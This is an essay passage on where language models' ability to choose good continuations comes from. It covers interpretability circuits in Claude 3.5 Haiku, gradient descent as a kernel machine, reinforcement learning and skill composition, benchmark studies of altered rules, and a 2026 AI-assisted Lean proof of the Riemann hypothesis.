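Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to deal with the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, since it writes one token at a time.

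Suppressing the features for "rabbit" at that point made the model end the line with "habit" instead, and it also changed the words in the middle of the line. Normally the "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal. The researchers also inserted features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its next line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. In one poem about a bot named Claude, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", so the inserted word evidently overrode both rhyme and sense.

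In the carrot poem, the same kind of change had no effect at any other token, so the choice of the last word depended on one token position. The model outputs one token at a time, but it makes some choices well in advance. This helps explain how it avoids the enormous number of bad continuations. Once it has selected "rabbit", it only has to find words that lead there, instead of writing a line and then finding a rhyme that fits at the end.

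Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan ahead, or their method may have missed the features in the other half.

### Running out of room on a line

Many emails, court rulings and computer programs in the training text have lines of limited width. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to track how many characters are on it, although its input is tokens rather than characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

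In one example, each line has room for 50 characters, and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which takes up 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine more with its space, so the model starts a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

The model tracks its position on the line with ten features, each active over a range of character counts. One is active from about 35 to 55 and another from about 45 to 65, so their relative strengths show where the count lies in the overlap. Together the features trace a curve in six dimensions, and the point representing the count moves along it as the line gets longer. The model represents the width of the earlier lines on a separate curve.

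Attention heads estimate how much room is left on the line by comparing the two curves. A head's weights rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a certain distance, and the resulting score is high when the remaining space is within a certain range. Several heads with different distances together give a fairly precise estimate. This method subtracts by rotation, similar to the clock arithmetic in Nanda's small network. Later layers combine the estimate with the length of the likely next word and raise or lower the probability of a line break.

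The experiments support this account. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the six dimensions that carry the character count, the model got much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly any worse at predicting other tokens. When they replaced the count with the average values for a different count, the model changed where it broke the line. They also found sequences of characters that disrupt the counting, much as an optical illusion disrupts a person's sense of length.

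Without intervention, the model adapted to every line width researchers tried, from 15 to 150 characters, usually by the third line. The line break is one of the most familiar tokens, so knowing that the model took it from its training text explains nothing. The difficulty is in deciding where to put it, and researchers can explain in some detail how the model makes this one choice.

### Is it still a look-up table?

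Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks which of two things a model's behaviour comes from. One is memorised entries in something like a table, with some randomness in the choice among them. The other is computation on representations, internal states that stand in for things as a map stands in for a city. He proposes four conditions that are together enough to make a state a representation of something:

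- The state carries information about the thing, so that knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the thing.
- The system can use that information. A map that someone can use only to mop up spilled milk doesn't meet this condition.
- Using the information makes the system's behaviour robust, meaning that it holds up when circumstances change a little.
- The state plays a causal part in that behaviour. A map of Toronto also carries information about the ink at the printer's, but this has no effect on how anyone finds their way around.

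The character count seems to meet all four criteria. A simple formula can recover it very accurately from the model's internal numbers after the first layer, later components use it, the behaviour holds across many line widths, and changing the count changes the line breaks. The Texas features are also a good candidate, though the evidence comes from fewer cases.

Yetman concludes that representations are responsible for some of what language models do, and leaves open whether the models have beliefs or understand anything. He also points out that a representation doesn't guarantee success. Someone who always holds the map upside down will consistently get lost. So a good selection rule requires the model to represent the right thing and to use that representation properly.

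Tables and representations aren't strict alternatives, because a model can have a table of representations. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it looks up the fact that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, much as people who know their addition tables do. Block's imaginary machine is unimpressive because its entries are whole conversations, so it only has to find the right one. When the entries are as small as two digits, most of the work is extracting the digits and combining the result with other information. "It's only looking things up" therefore has the same weakness as "it's only recombining fragments", because how much either explains depends on the size of the pieces.

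### How much the circuits leave out

Researchers chose these examples partly because the research on them succeeded. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They traced circuits through a substitute model that doesn't fully match the original, and some of their changes had to be unnaturally strong. For example, to make the model give synonyms instead of opposites, they had to set the features for "synonym" to six times their usual activity.

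The method also can't explain why an attention head puts its weight where it does, because it records those weights and takes them as given. In the French version of the question about "small", part of the path from "opposite" to "large" ran through a change in where the heads put their weight, and the method couldn't trace that step. This omission matters a great deal for the relocation objection, because choosing which earlier information to use is a large part of the selection rule.

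Descriptions of features can be misleading too. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes how features that looked precise turned out to be vague on closer inspection. A feature that researchers labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection. Different teams mapping the same model also got different results.

The two best-known teams in this field have since lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards solving specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to understand models' mechanisms completely, but this has proven difficult, and the team now gives more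 weight to research that could help with safety within about 18 months.

Part of the reason for the change is that models' written reasoning may become a less useful guide to what they compute. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. To learn how such a model reached its answer, researchers have to examine its internal computations.

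One newer approach translates a model's internal numbers into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a list of these numbers in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved much of the information. The training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, but they became more informative as it went on. A good description shows what the model has computed by a certain point, but not how it computed it.

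Some researchers think a full account is much more achievable than this suggests. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on studying neurons directly because they misread the evidence and had poor tools. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of a model's neurons, by its most generous measure. In Qwen3-32B, a newer model from Alibaba, his preliminary estimate is that roughly 90 per cent have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and that only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Neurons that seem to have unrelated functions often turn out to have developed them from a single one. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

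Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Other recent work offers some support. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also finds that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than programs trained for the task on labelled examples.

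Even if all of this holds up, describing every neuron would be something like listing the workers on Cummins's assembly line without explaining how their tasks fit together. A model has a vast number of neurons, and the ones that matter change from one token to the next.

### What remains of the mystery

The circuits do answer the relocation objection for some narrow abilities, where moving the question from the answer to the choice was a step towards solving it. They meet Dennett's condition that an explanation of intelligence shouldn't rely on another intelligent part. The line-break circuit, for example, contains a running count, a rotation and a comparison, each far simpler than the ability they produce together.

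The circuits also show that "fragments of training text" is usually a poor description of what the model combines. Induction heads copy strings, but from the current text, not the training text. The other circuits combine things like an approximate sum, a last digit, the state of Texas or the number of characters left on a line. The model computes most of these separately for each text, and some never appear in its output.

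Nobody can yet explain in general how a model comes to use the right circuit. Before the addition features can help with a journal's year of publication, something in the model has to establish that the year depends on a sum, and which numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a challenge for future work. The same explanation is missing for the taxi question. A circuit for dividing and rounding up would explain how a model gets from nine people and four seats to three taxis, but not how a sentence about people and taxis activates that circuit when a slightly different sentence would require multiplication.

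## Where does a model's ability to choose come from?

Training produced both the circuit that counts the characters on a line and Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of looking up the last digits of a sum. Nobody at Anthropic programmed either one, and the weights were essentially random numbers when training began. The people who wrote the training text also made many choices in writing it, and some researchers think the intelligence in a model's answers really belongs to those writers.

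### Many small corrections

The training procedure is called gradient descent. For each weight, the software works out whether raising it slightly would increase or reduce the penalty for bad predictions, and by how much. These numbers together make up the gradient. The software then subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights:

$w_{s+1} = w_s - \epsilon \nabla L(w_s)$,

where $w_s$ is the list of all the weights after $s$ steps, $L$ is the penalty and $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.001.

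This formula has no term for methods or reasons, but some corrections help with far more text than others. For a passage containing "37 divided by 5, rounded up, is 8", a correction that makes the model slightly better at division also helps with recipes, accounts and schoolbooks, while one that only makes "8" more likely after that exact string helps with one passage. The software combines the corrections for many passages at each step, so changes that improve predictions across many passages build up, while changes that help some passages but hurt others tend to cancel out.

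A model therefore predicts some text better if it works out the answer. If a model has learned only that a digit comes next, it gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, and its penalty is about 2.3 every time. A model that does the division has a penalty close to zero.

Storing the answers would also reduce the penalty, but only for a limited number of sums. There are ten billion ordered pairs of whole numbers below 100,000, and a table of their sums would need about 17.6 bits for each pair. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the table would take up 49 billion parameters. Most of those sums never appear in any text, so training couldn't fill in the table. A general method for adding, like Chiang's imaginary calculator program, avoids both problems.

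Each step of gradient descent, though, only adjusts the current weights to reduce the penalty, so training can end with a patchwork of rules of thumb, like the one Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition, instead of the best method. If the training text had only a few questions about taxis, a model could predict the answers well by storing them, and little would push it towards dividing and rounding up.

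This account of training meets Dennett's condition for explaining intelligence, since subtracting a number from a weight takes no intelligence. It also explains why training on a lot of varied text is likely to produce a good selection rule. But it doesn't show what the rule is, and the same formula also produces models that answer badly.

### An answer as a weighted sum of examples

One mathematical result seems to describe exactly what gradient descent produces, and it sounds much like the recombination claim. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, compared neural networks with kernel machines, an older kind of program. A kernel machine compares a new input with its training examples, using a measure of similarity called a kernel, and gives the more similar examples more weight in the output. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022)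 explains that people usually choose the kernel by hand, and that they can see which examples were responsible for an output because those are the closest ones.

Domingos proved that if the training steps are small enough, a trained network's output for an input $x$ is approximately

$y = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i) + b$,

where the $x_i$ are the training examples, $K$ measures similarity, $a_i$ reflects how strongly example $i$ was pushing on the output during training, and $b$ is what the network would have produced before any training.

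The proof works by adding up what each example did to the network. Suppose that a training passage raises one weight by 0.02 and lowers another by 0.01. Take a question for which the score of some answer rises by 3 for each unit added to the first weight and falls by 1 for each unit added to the second. The step raises that score by $0.02 \times 3 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.07$. For another question, the score might rise by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 2 for each unit of the second, in which case the two changes cancel out and the passage has no effect. The kernel totals this kind of overlap over the whole course of training:

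$K(x, x_i) = \int \nabla y(x) \cdot \nabla y(x_i)\, dt$.

This result supports the recombination claim in one sense. Domingos describes a network's weights as "effectively a superposition of the training examples", and the formula shows that everything in an answer comes from those examples, apart from what the network's design and starting weights contribute. Domingos also argued that the result casts doubt on the common view that neural networks discover new ways of representing their data. The result would also help explain why networks can fail badly on inputs unlike anything in their training.

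However, each example enters the sum through the change it makes to the weights, not as a piece of text. The formula adds up the effects of those changes on a score. It is closely related to the influence functions that Anthropic used to trace answers to training passages, which often shared no wording with the answer.

The theorem also can't settle how a model works, because it applies to models that work differently. One network might add hours by rotating through angles and another by looking up stored sums, but if gradient descent trained both, both are weighted sums of their training examples. The same is true of a model that gives the right number of taxis for 37 people and one that gives the wrong number.

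They differ in how much each example counts, which depends on a measure of similarity that comes from the network. In an ordinary kernel machine, a person chooses this measure in advance. In Domingos's version, it depends on how every weight affected the output at each stage of training. Two inputs can look completely different and still be close by this measure, as the peaks of a wave are in his example. The theorem allows a question about taxis to be close to one about egg boxes because both need the same calculation, or to one about taxi fares because both contain the word "taxi".

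Domingos points out that, unlike in typical kernel machines, the $a_i$ also vary with the question, so the importance of each stored example isn't fixed. The formula's appeal to similarity isn't empty, because in principle someone could calculate $K$ without knowing the right answer. But that calculation would contain most of what we wanted to know about the selection rule.

The proof assumes infinitely small steps and plain gradient descent. Domingos thought a similar result probably holds for the variants developers use, but did not prove it.

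### Rewarding whole solutions

Pretraining corrects a model one token at a time. In post-training, developers use reinforcement learning with checked answers, which scores whole solutions. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks each final answer. Training then makes the tokens in correct solutions more probable and the tokens in wrong solutions less probable.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to pick solutions it could already produce. They compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ tries.

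The models that had been through reinforcement learning did better with one try, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 tries before reinforcement learning than after it. In another experiment, training raised the score for a single try from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the score for 256 tries gradually fell.

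Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right. For 24 of them, it had produced at least one valid solution, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain its correct answers. The researchers also found, on two competition problems, that the original model would have been quite likely to write the solutions produced after reinforcement learning.

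If a model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, it has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 128 tries (its pass@128). Raising that 2 per cent to nearly 100 would barely change its pass@128, but it would make the model far more useful to anyone who asks once and can't check the answer. The model would also be choosing better among combinations it could already produce, and on the relocation objection, that ability to choose is what needs explaining.

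If Yue and colleagues are right, pretraining does nearly all of the selecting, and later training adds only a small part. Raising a model's success rate from one in 128 tries to every try amounts to halving the options seven times, while singling out one sequence of twenty tokens takes about 312 halvings. The comparison is rough because many differently worded solutions would count as correct, but solutions are also usually much longer than twenty tokens.

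### New skills from old ones

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, thought that such tests were too easy to reveal new skills, because the original models could already solve most of the problems. They invented a task that would not have appeared in any model's pretraining data, using 25 functions that change a string of letters and have meaningless names such as "func_16". One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another adds the string's mirror image to the end. Applying them in that order turns "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then "tiheassaehit". Applying them in the opposite order produces "tiheasaehit".

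First, the researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B each function separately. Then they hid the definitions and trained copies of the model in different ways. The test problems combined functions that the model had never combined during this second stage:

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near zero |
| Imitating its own correct solutions to pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
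| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on chains of four from about 1 to 15 per cent, although the model had never trained on a chain longer than two. On chains of five, the trained model's lead over the original grew from 4 percentage points with one try to about 25 with 1,024.

Reinforcement learning on pairs also changed the kind of errors the model made. On three-function problems, more than half of the original model's failures came from ignoring that there were several functions. After the training, that error disappeared, and the usual mistake was to get a single function wrong. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18. Accuracy with three numbers rose from about 17 to 35 per cent, provided the model had already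 learned the game's basic skills.

This experiment separates knowing the pieces from choosing how to combine them more clearly than most do. The model had learned all 25 functions before the second stage, so knowing them can't explain the improvement. It still had to learn how to combine them, which it did from a program that marked its answers right or wrong, even if the results can be called recombination of familiar methods.

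The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. On Yuan and colleagues' easier problems, extra tries closed the gap, just as Yue and colleagues had found. Whether a model "could already" solve a problem also depends on how many tries it is allowed. Both groups acknowledge that even random typing would succeed with unlimited tries. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts can technically solve it, but that hardly matters to anyone using the model.

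Newer work mostly supports the view that reinforcement learning can build something new out of existing parts. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small transformer on rules for rewriting strings of symbols, so they knew everything in its pretraining and could check its every step. Reinforcement learning first made the single steps more reliable. Then the model began merging several steps into one valid shortcut and reusing these shortcuts. Training the model to imitate its own correct answers worked less well because it produced many invalid shortcuts, which suggests that the benefit came from being selective about solutions rather than producing more of them. In a test on simplifying logic circuits, Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, found valid shortened solutions within 16 tries that it had rarely found in 1,024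 before reinforcement learning.

But reinforcement learning can't reward a solution that the model never produces. Yuan and colleagues' model attempted each problem 16 times, and the software discarded problems on which all 16 attempts were right or all were wrong, since no attempt was then better than the others. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, only about 1.6 per cent of batches of 16 contain a success. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this problem with chains of four string functions, on which reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3 per cent accuracy. Training first on examples of combined functions brought accuracy to about 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50.

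Researchers still disagree about how much help a model needs at the start. In *Select and Improve* (2026), which used chains of arithmetic problems, reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to combine problems from two to as many as five, but only if the model had already seen some combined examples. Without them, it didn't improve at all, even though it could solve the problems separately. *Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

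The kind of training also matters. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69 per cent on each, but rarely solved problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of combined problems in training. That explanation fits *Composition-RL* (2026), where training on two-part problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40 to 69 per cent.

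Combining known skills also seems easier than finding a new kind of solution. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned through reinforcement learning to write programs that simulate moving objects. Their success rate rose from nearly zero to 60 to 70 per cent on tasks that combined skills in unfamiliar ways, but stayed near zero on tasks that needed a qualitatively different approach. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models playing Countdown learned to build expressions in arrangements they hadn't practised, but still had difficulty with some lopsided ones.

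These experiments used small models and mostly artificial tasks, and Yuan and colleagues say theirs may not capture the complexity of real reasoning. The experiments are better evidence of what reinforcement learning can do than of how much of a leading model's ability comes from it.

### When a program outside the model does some of the choosing

Selection can also happen without any change to the model's weights. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, searches for better computer programs. A person supplies a first attempt and a program that scores attempts, for instance by running them and measuring their speed. A language model reads some of the best attempts so far and proposes changes. AlphaEvolve scores the new versions, keeps promising ones, and includes them in later prompts to the model.

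One of its results was a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49 when applied twice.

This arrangement is close to Valéry's pair of inventors, except that a simple test identifies the improvements. Even if only one proposal in a thousand is an improvement, a computer that can test thousands will probably find one. Narrowing a thousand proposals to one is equivalent to halving the set about ten times. The next round starts from the improved program, so the gains can build up.

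The test isn't enough on its own, because nearly all random changes to a program would break it. The model has to propose changes that are sensible enough to be worth testing. The method also works only where someone can write a program that scores the results, and nobody has written one that can judge whether a letter of condolence is good. When such a system finds something new, its success is evidence about the model and the test together.

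### The people who wrote the text

Another answer is that the intelligence came from the people who wrote the training text. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that we should think of large models as we do of writing, markets and bureaucracies, not primarily as intelligent agents. A market price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and people can use it without understanding the whole economy. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote, and on the judgments of the people who rated the model's answers.

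One of the four, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, is blunter in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025), where he calls language models a new form of information retrieval and compares fear of them to having nightmares about card catalogues. He borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun between intelligence, which belongs to a person and dies with them, and intellect, which is intelligence stored in signs, rules and habits. Inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it can learn it. On this view, a model provides intellect. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), Shalizi adds that models write by formula, that much of human culture is also formulaic, and that this is fine.

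This view explains a good deal about how models choose. The training text records choices people made before any model existed. Most authors reject many bad sentences before publishing a good one, and pretraining penalises a model whenever it gives low probability to what they chose. Much of the model's standard for a good continuation therefore comes from people. As Farrell and colleagues say, the view also predicts that models will be most accurate in situations common in their training text and least accurate in rare or new ones.

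But the choices people made when writing the training text don't explain why some programs use it so much better than others. Infini-gram had trillions of tokens to draw on, yet a transformer trained on similar text strays off topic much less. This counts against Farrell and colleagues' claim that the algorithms "are not really the key to the models' success".

Shalizi suggests testing how much the algorithm matters by giving other methods of learning from text the same resources. He mentions combining infini-gram with older techniques, and accepts that the results may be worse than conventional language models, but says the failures would be instructive. If the other methods did nearly as well, that would strongly support the view that the text matters most.

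His own account of how models work also leaves the selection rule unexplained. He writes that parts such as attention determine "when to treat different-looking contexts as similar", which lets a model respond sensibly to requests that aren't in its training text. As with Domingos's kernel, we still need to know how the model came to treat the right contexts as similar.

Shalizi retells how, in January 1956, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had designed a program to prove theorems in logic, but their computer hadn't arrived. They wrote the program's rules on index cards, along with facts such as the axioms of logic, and gave the cards to Simon's wife, their three children and some graduate students. By following the cards, the group proved theorems, even though the youngest child was nine. The intelligence was plainly in the cards, and Newell and Simon had put it there. The people who wrote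 a language model's training text likewise supplied the facts and described many of the methods, but the model's rules for when to use each one were produced by gradient descent, not written by anyone.

Shalizi also denies that language models reason or plan. Lindsey and colleagues' experiment with the rhyming poem is evidence against at least his claim about planning. Post-training now adds something that isn't in any author's text. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, people wrote the string puzzles and the checking program, but the model wrote the solutions it learned from.

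The mathematician Nestor Guillen applied the cultural view to research in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, published on Terence Tao's blog in September 2026. Guillen asks what it would mean if a language model settled a famous problem, such as whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and argues that mathematicians should take communal pride in such a result. He borrows the mathematician William Thurston's point that the value of mathematics lies in the understanding people gain, not only in knowing which statements are true.

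Guillen had nearly finished the essay when Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge announced such a breakdown for one version of the equations, and OpenAI announced that an internal model had found one for a related version. Buckmaster gave considerable credit to earlier ideas from the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Guillen took this as support for his view of language models.

It does support the claim that new results depend on a community's earlier work. But other specialists presumably knew those ideas and hadn't found the construction, so the ideas alone don't explain how anyone found the right way to use them. Guillen's argument doesn't depend on that explanation. Mathematicians can be proud of a model's proof for the same reason teachers can be proud of a student's, even if they can't say how the student thought of it.

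## What do answers to new problems show?

The recombination claim's predictions about unfamiliar problems depend on what counts as a fragment. If fragments are exact strings, a model should fail wherever nobody has written anything similar. If they are patterns with slots, it should handle new names and numbers in a familiar kind of question but go wrong when the rule for filling the slots changes. If they are methods, it might solve any problem that a combination of known methods can solve, and the only thing it should never produce is a new method.

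Between 2023 and 2025, researchers mostly tested the first two predictions, and models often failed as a critic would expect. In 2026, models helped solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so only the third prediction is still worth arguing about.

### Familiar tasks under altered rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed a rule in each of eleven tasks that language models did well. One task was adding two-digit numbers. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base ten but 100 in base nine, which has no digit 9, so you carry when a column reaches nine. Other tasks included judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and working with a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero.

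The four models tested, including GPT-4, did consistently worse under the altered rules, though they rarely failed completely. GPT-4 was much worse at adding in base nine than in base ten, even though it could usually say which number comes next in base nine, so misunderstanding the new rule wasn't the main problem.

Models also tended to do better in bases eight and sixteen, which programmers use, than in nine and eleven. Base nine is hardly more difficult than base eight for someone following the rule, so the difference must come largely from how much text uses each base. This is good evidence that these models relied on familiar patterns.

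In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the wording of problems instead of the rules. They took 100 questions from a popular collection of school arithmetic problems and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. A model that works out the answer should do about equally well on every version. Scores fell by 0.3 to 9.2 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-4o's score fell least, from 95.2 to 94.9 per cent, so it can't have depended much on remembering the original questions.

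A second change, adding irrelevant remarks to the problems, lowered scores far more. Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but several models subtracted the five small ones. Scores fell by over 65 per cent for the worst-affected model and by 17.5 per cent for o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length.

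In school problems, nearly every number matters, and "but five of them" often introduces a subtraction. The models seem to have applied a pattern that fits most such questions but not this one. This supports the version of the recombination claim in which the fragments are patterns with slots. But the drop in performance varied so much between models that it can't be a fixed consequence of predicting tokens.

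### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by another group at Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, tested models on puzzles that could be made steadily harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves. Models that reason at length before answering, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, solved small towers, but their accuracy fell to zero on larger ones. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle hardly helped. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models also began to write less reasoning, even though they had room for more.

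Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which began partly as a joke but raised two objections. First, in another puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a three-person boat, no solution exists, yet the researchers had counted the models' failure to find one as an error. Second, the Tower of Hanoi test required models to write out every move, and a fifteen-disk tower takes 32,767 moves. In a small trial, Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the moves, and the models did well.

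Long answers also give a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time will finish a ten-disk tower, which takes 1,023 moves, in only 36 per cent of attempts. With twelve disks, the figure is under 2 per cent. A small, constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse in performance as disks are added, even if the model has learned the method.

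These objections don't affect one of the original findings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes only eleven. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web has many worked examples of the Tower of Hanoi and few of the larger river crossings. Familiarity with a puzzle evidently affected that model's performance a great deal, and more than the length of the solution did.

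Developers have since replaced all of these models. In 2026, their successors attempted problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, so the web had no worked solutions for the models to learn from.

### A proof that nobody had written

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, is about how the prime numbers are spread out. Nobody can predict the next prime from the previous ones, but mathematicians can estimate how many there are up to any given number. As Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, explains, the hypothesis is that the true count never strays too far from the estimate. In one precise version,

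$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \dfrac{\sqrt{x}\,\log x}{8\pi}$ for $x \geq 2657$,

where $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is the estimate. Up to a trillion there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the formula limits the error to 1.1 million. The actual error is about 38,000. Mathematicians had long believed the hypothesis, and had proved hundreds of results that depend on it, but nobody could prove the hypothesis itself.

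On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and not an easier one, and several independently written checking programs had accepted it.

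The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported the news in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The title is ironic, and he added a note to say so because some readers thought he was insulting the models. The string version of the recombination claim predicts that models can't produce such a proof, since the training text contained none to copy. Charitable readers can't have supplied the coherence either, because computer programs checked the apparent proof.

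These programs probably also did some of the selecting. A writer who got only one line in a million wrong would make about 17 mistakes in a text of this length, and a single mistake is enough to invalidate a proof, so Claude presumably relied on Lean to catch errors as it went. But a checker only rejects invalid steps; it doesn't identify which valid ones lead towards the Riemann hypothesis.

### An old argument with a new part

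*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement at length. In it, Alpöge calls the new proof a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's proof of a different version of the hypothesis. That version, which mathematicians proved long ago, replaces whole numbers with something like polynomials.

Stepanov's method limits how many points there can be by counting the roots of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, and a root of multiplicity 50 counts as 50 of them. If such a polynomial has a root of multiplicity 50 at every point to be counted, there can be at most 20 points. A root has multiplicity at least 50 if the polynomial's first 49 derivatives are also zero there, though Stepanov's setting requires a modified kind of differentiation. Differentiation has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, because nobody knows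 what it would mean to differentiate the number 12.

Alpöge had been trying to combine "two quite different ideas" from a simplified version of the problem, and steered Claude towards a setting where they might apply to the real problem. There, they looked at theta lifts, operations that carry objects from one part of number theory into another. Claude suggested applying them in a chain, with each link doing the job of one unit of multiplicity. It proposed that the chain should have $\sqrt{X}$ links for a sum of length $X$, or a million links for a sum with a trillion terms. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that Claude had made tens of contributions like it.

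Stepanov's argument and theta lifts are both in the literature, so the step is a recombination if methods count as fragments. But the literature contains an enormous number of methods, and the experts who knew these two had not combined them in this way. The proof required choosing something to replace multiplicity and then the right amount of it, and the presence of both methods in the training text doesn't explain either choice.

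Alpöge made some of the choices himself. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, calls the result unusual among recent ones because it seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2026) goes further in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, arguing that current AI could not have done it alone. This has some support from an earlier attempt, in which Anthropic asked Claude to settle the hypothesis and Claude failed, producing a lesser result along the way.

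Marcus is probably right that a bare request would not have been enough in November. But Alpöge says that he chose the starting point and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Human guidance also can't be essential to such results in general. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Quanta's reporter contrasted this case with the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

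### Whose ideas were they?

Other results of 2026 also clearly build on earlier human work. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the best-known questions about them was whether the speed of a smooth flow can become infinite in a finite time. In September, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that this can happen when an outside force pushes the fluid.

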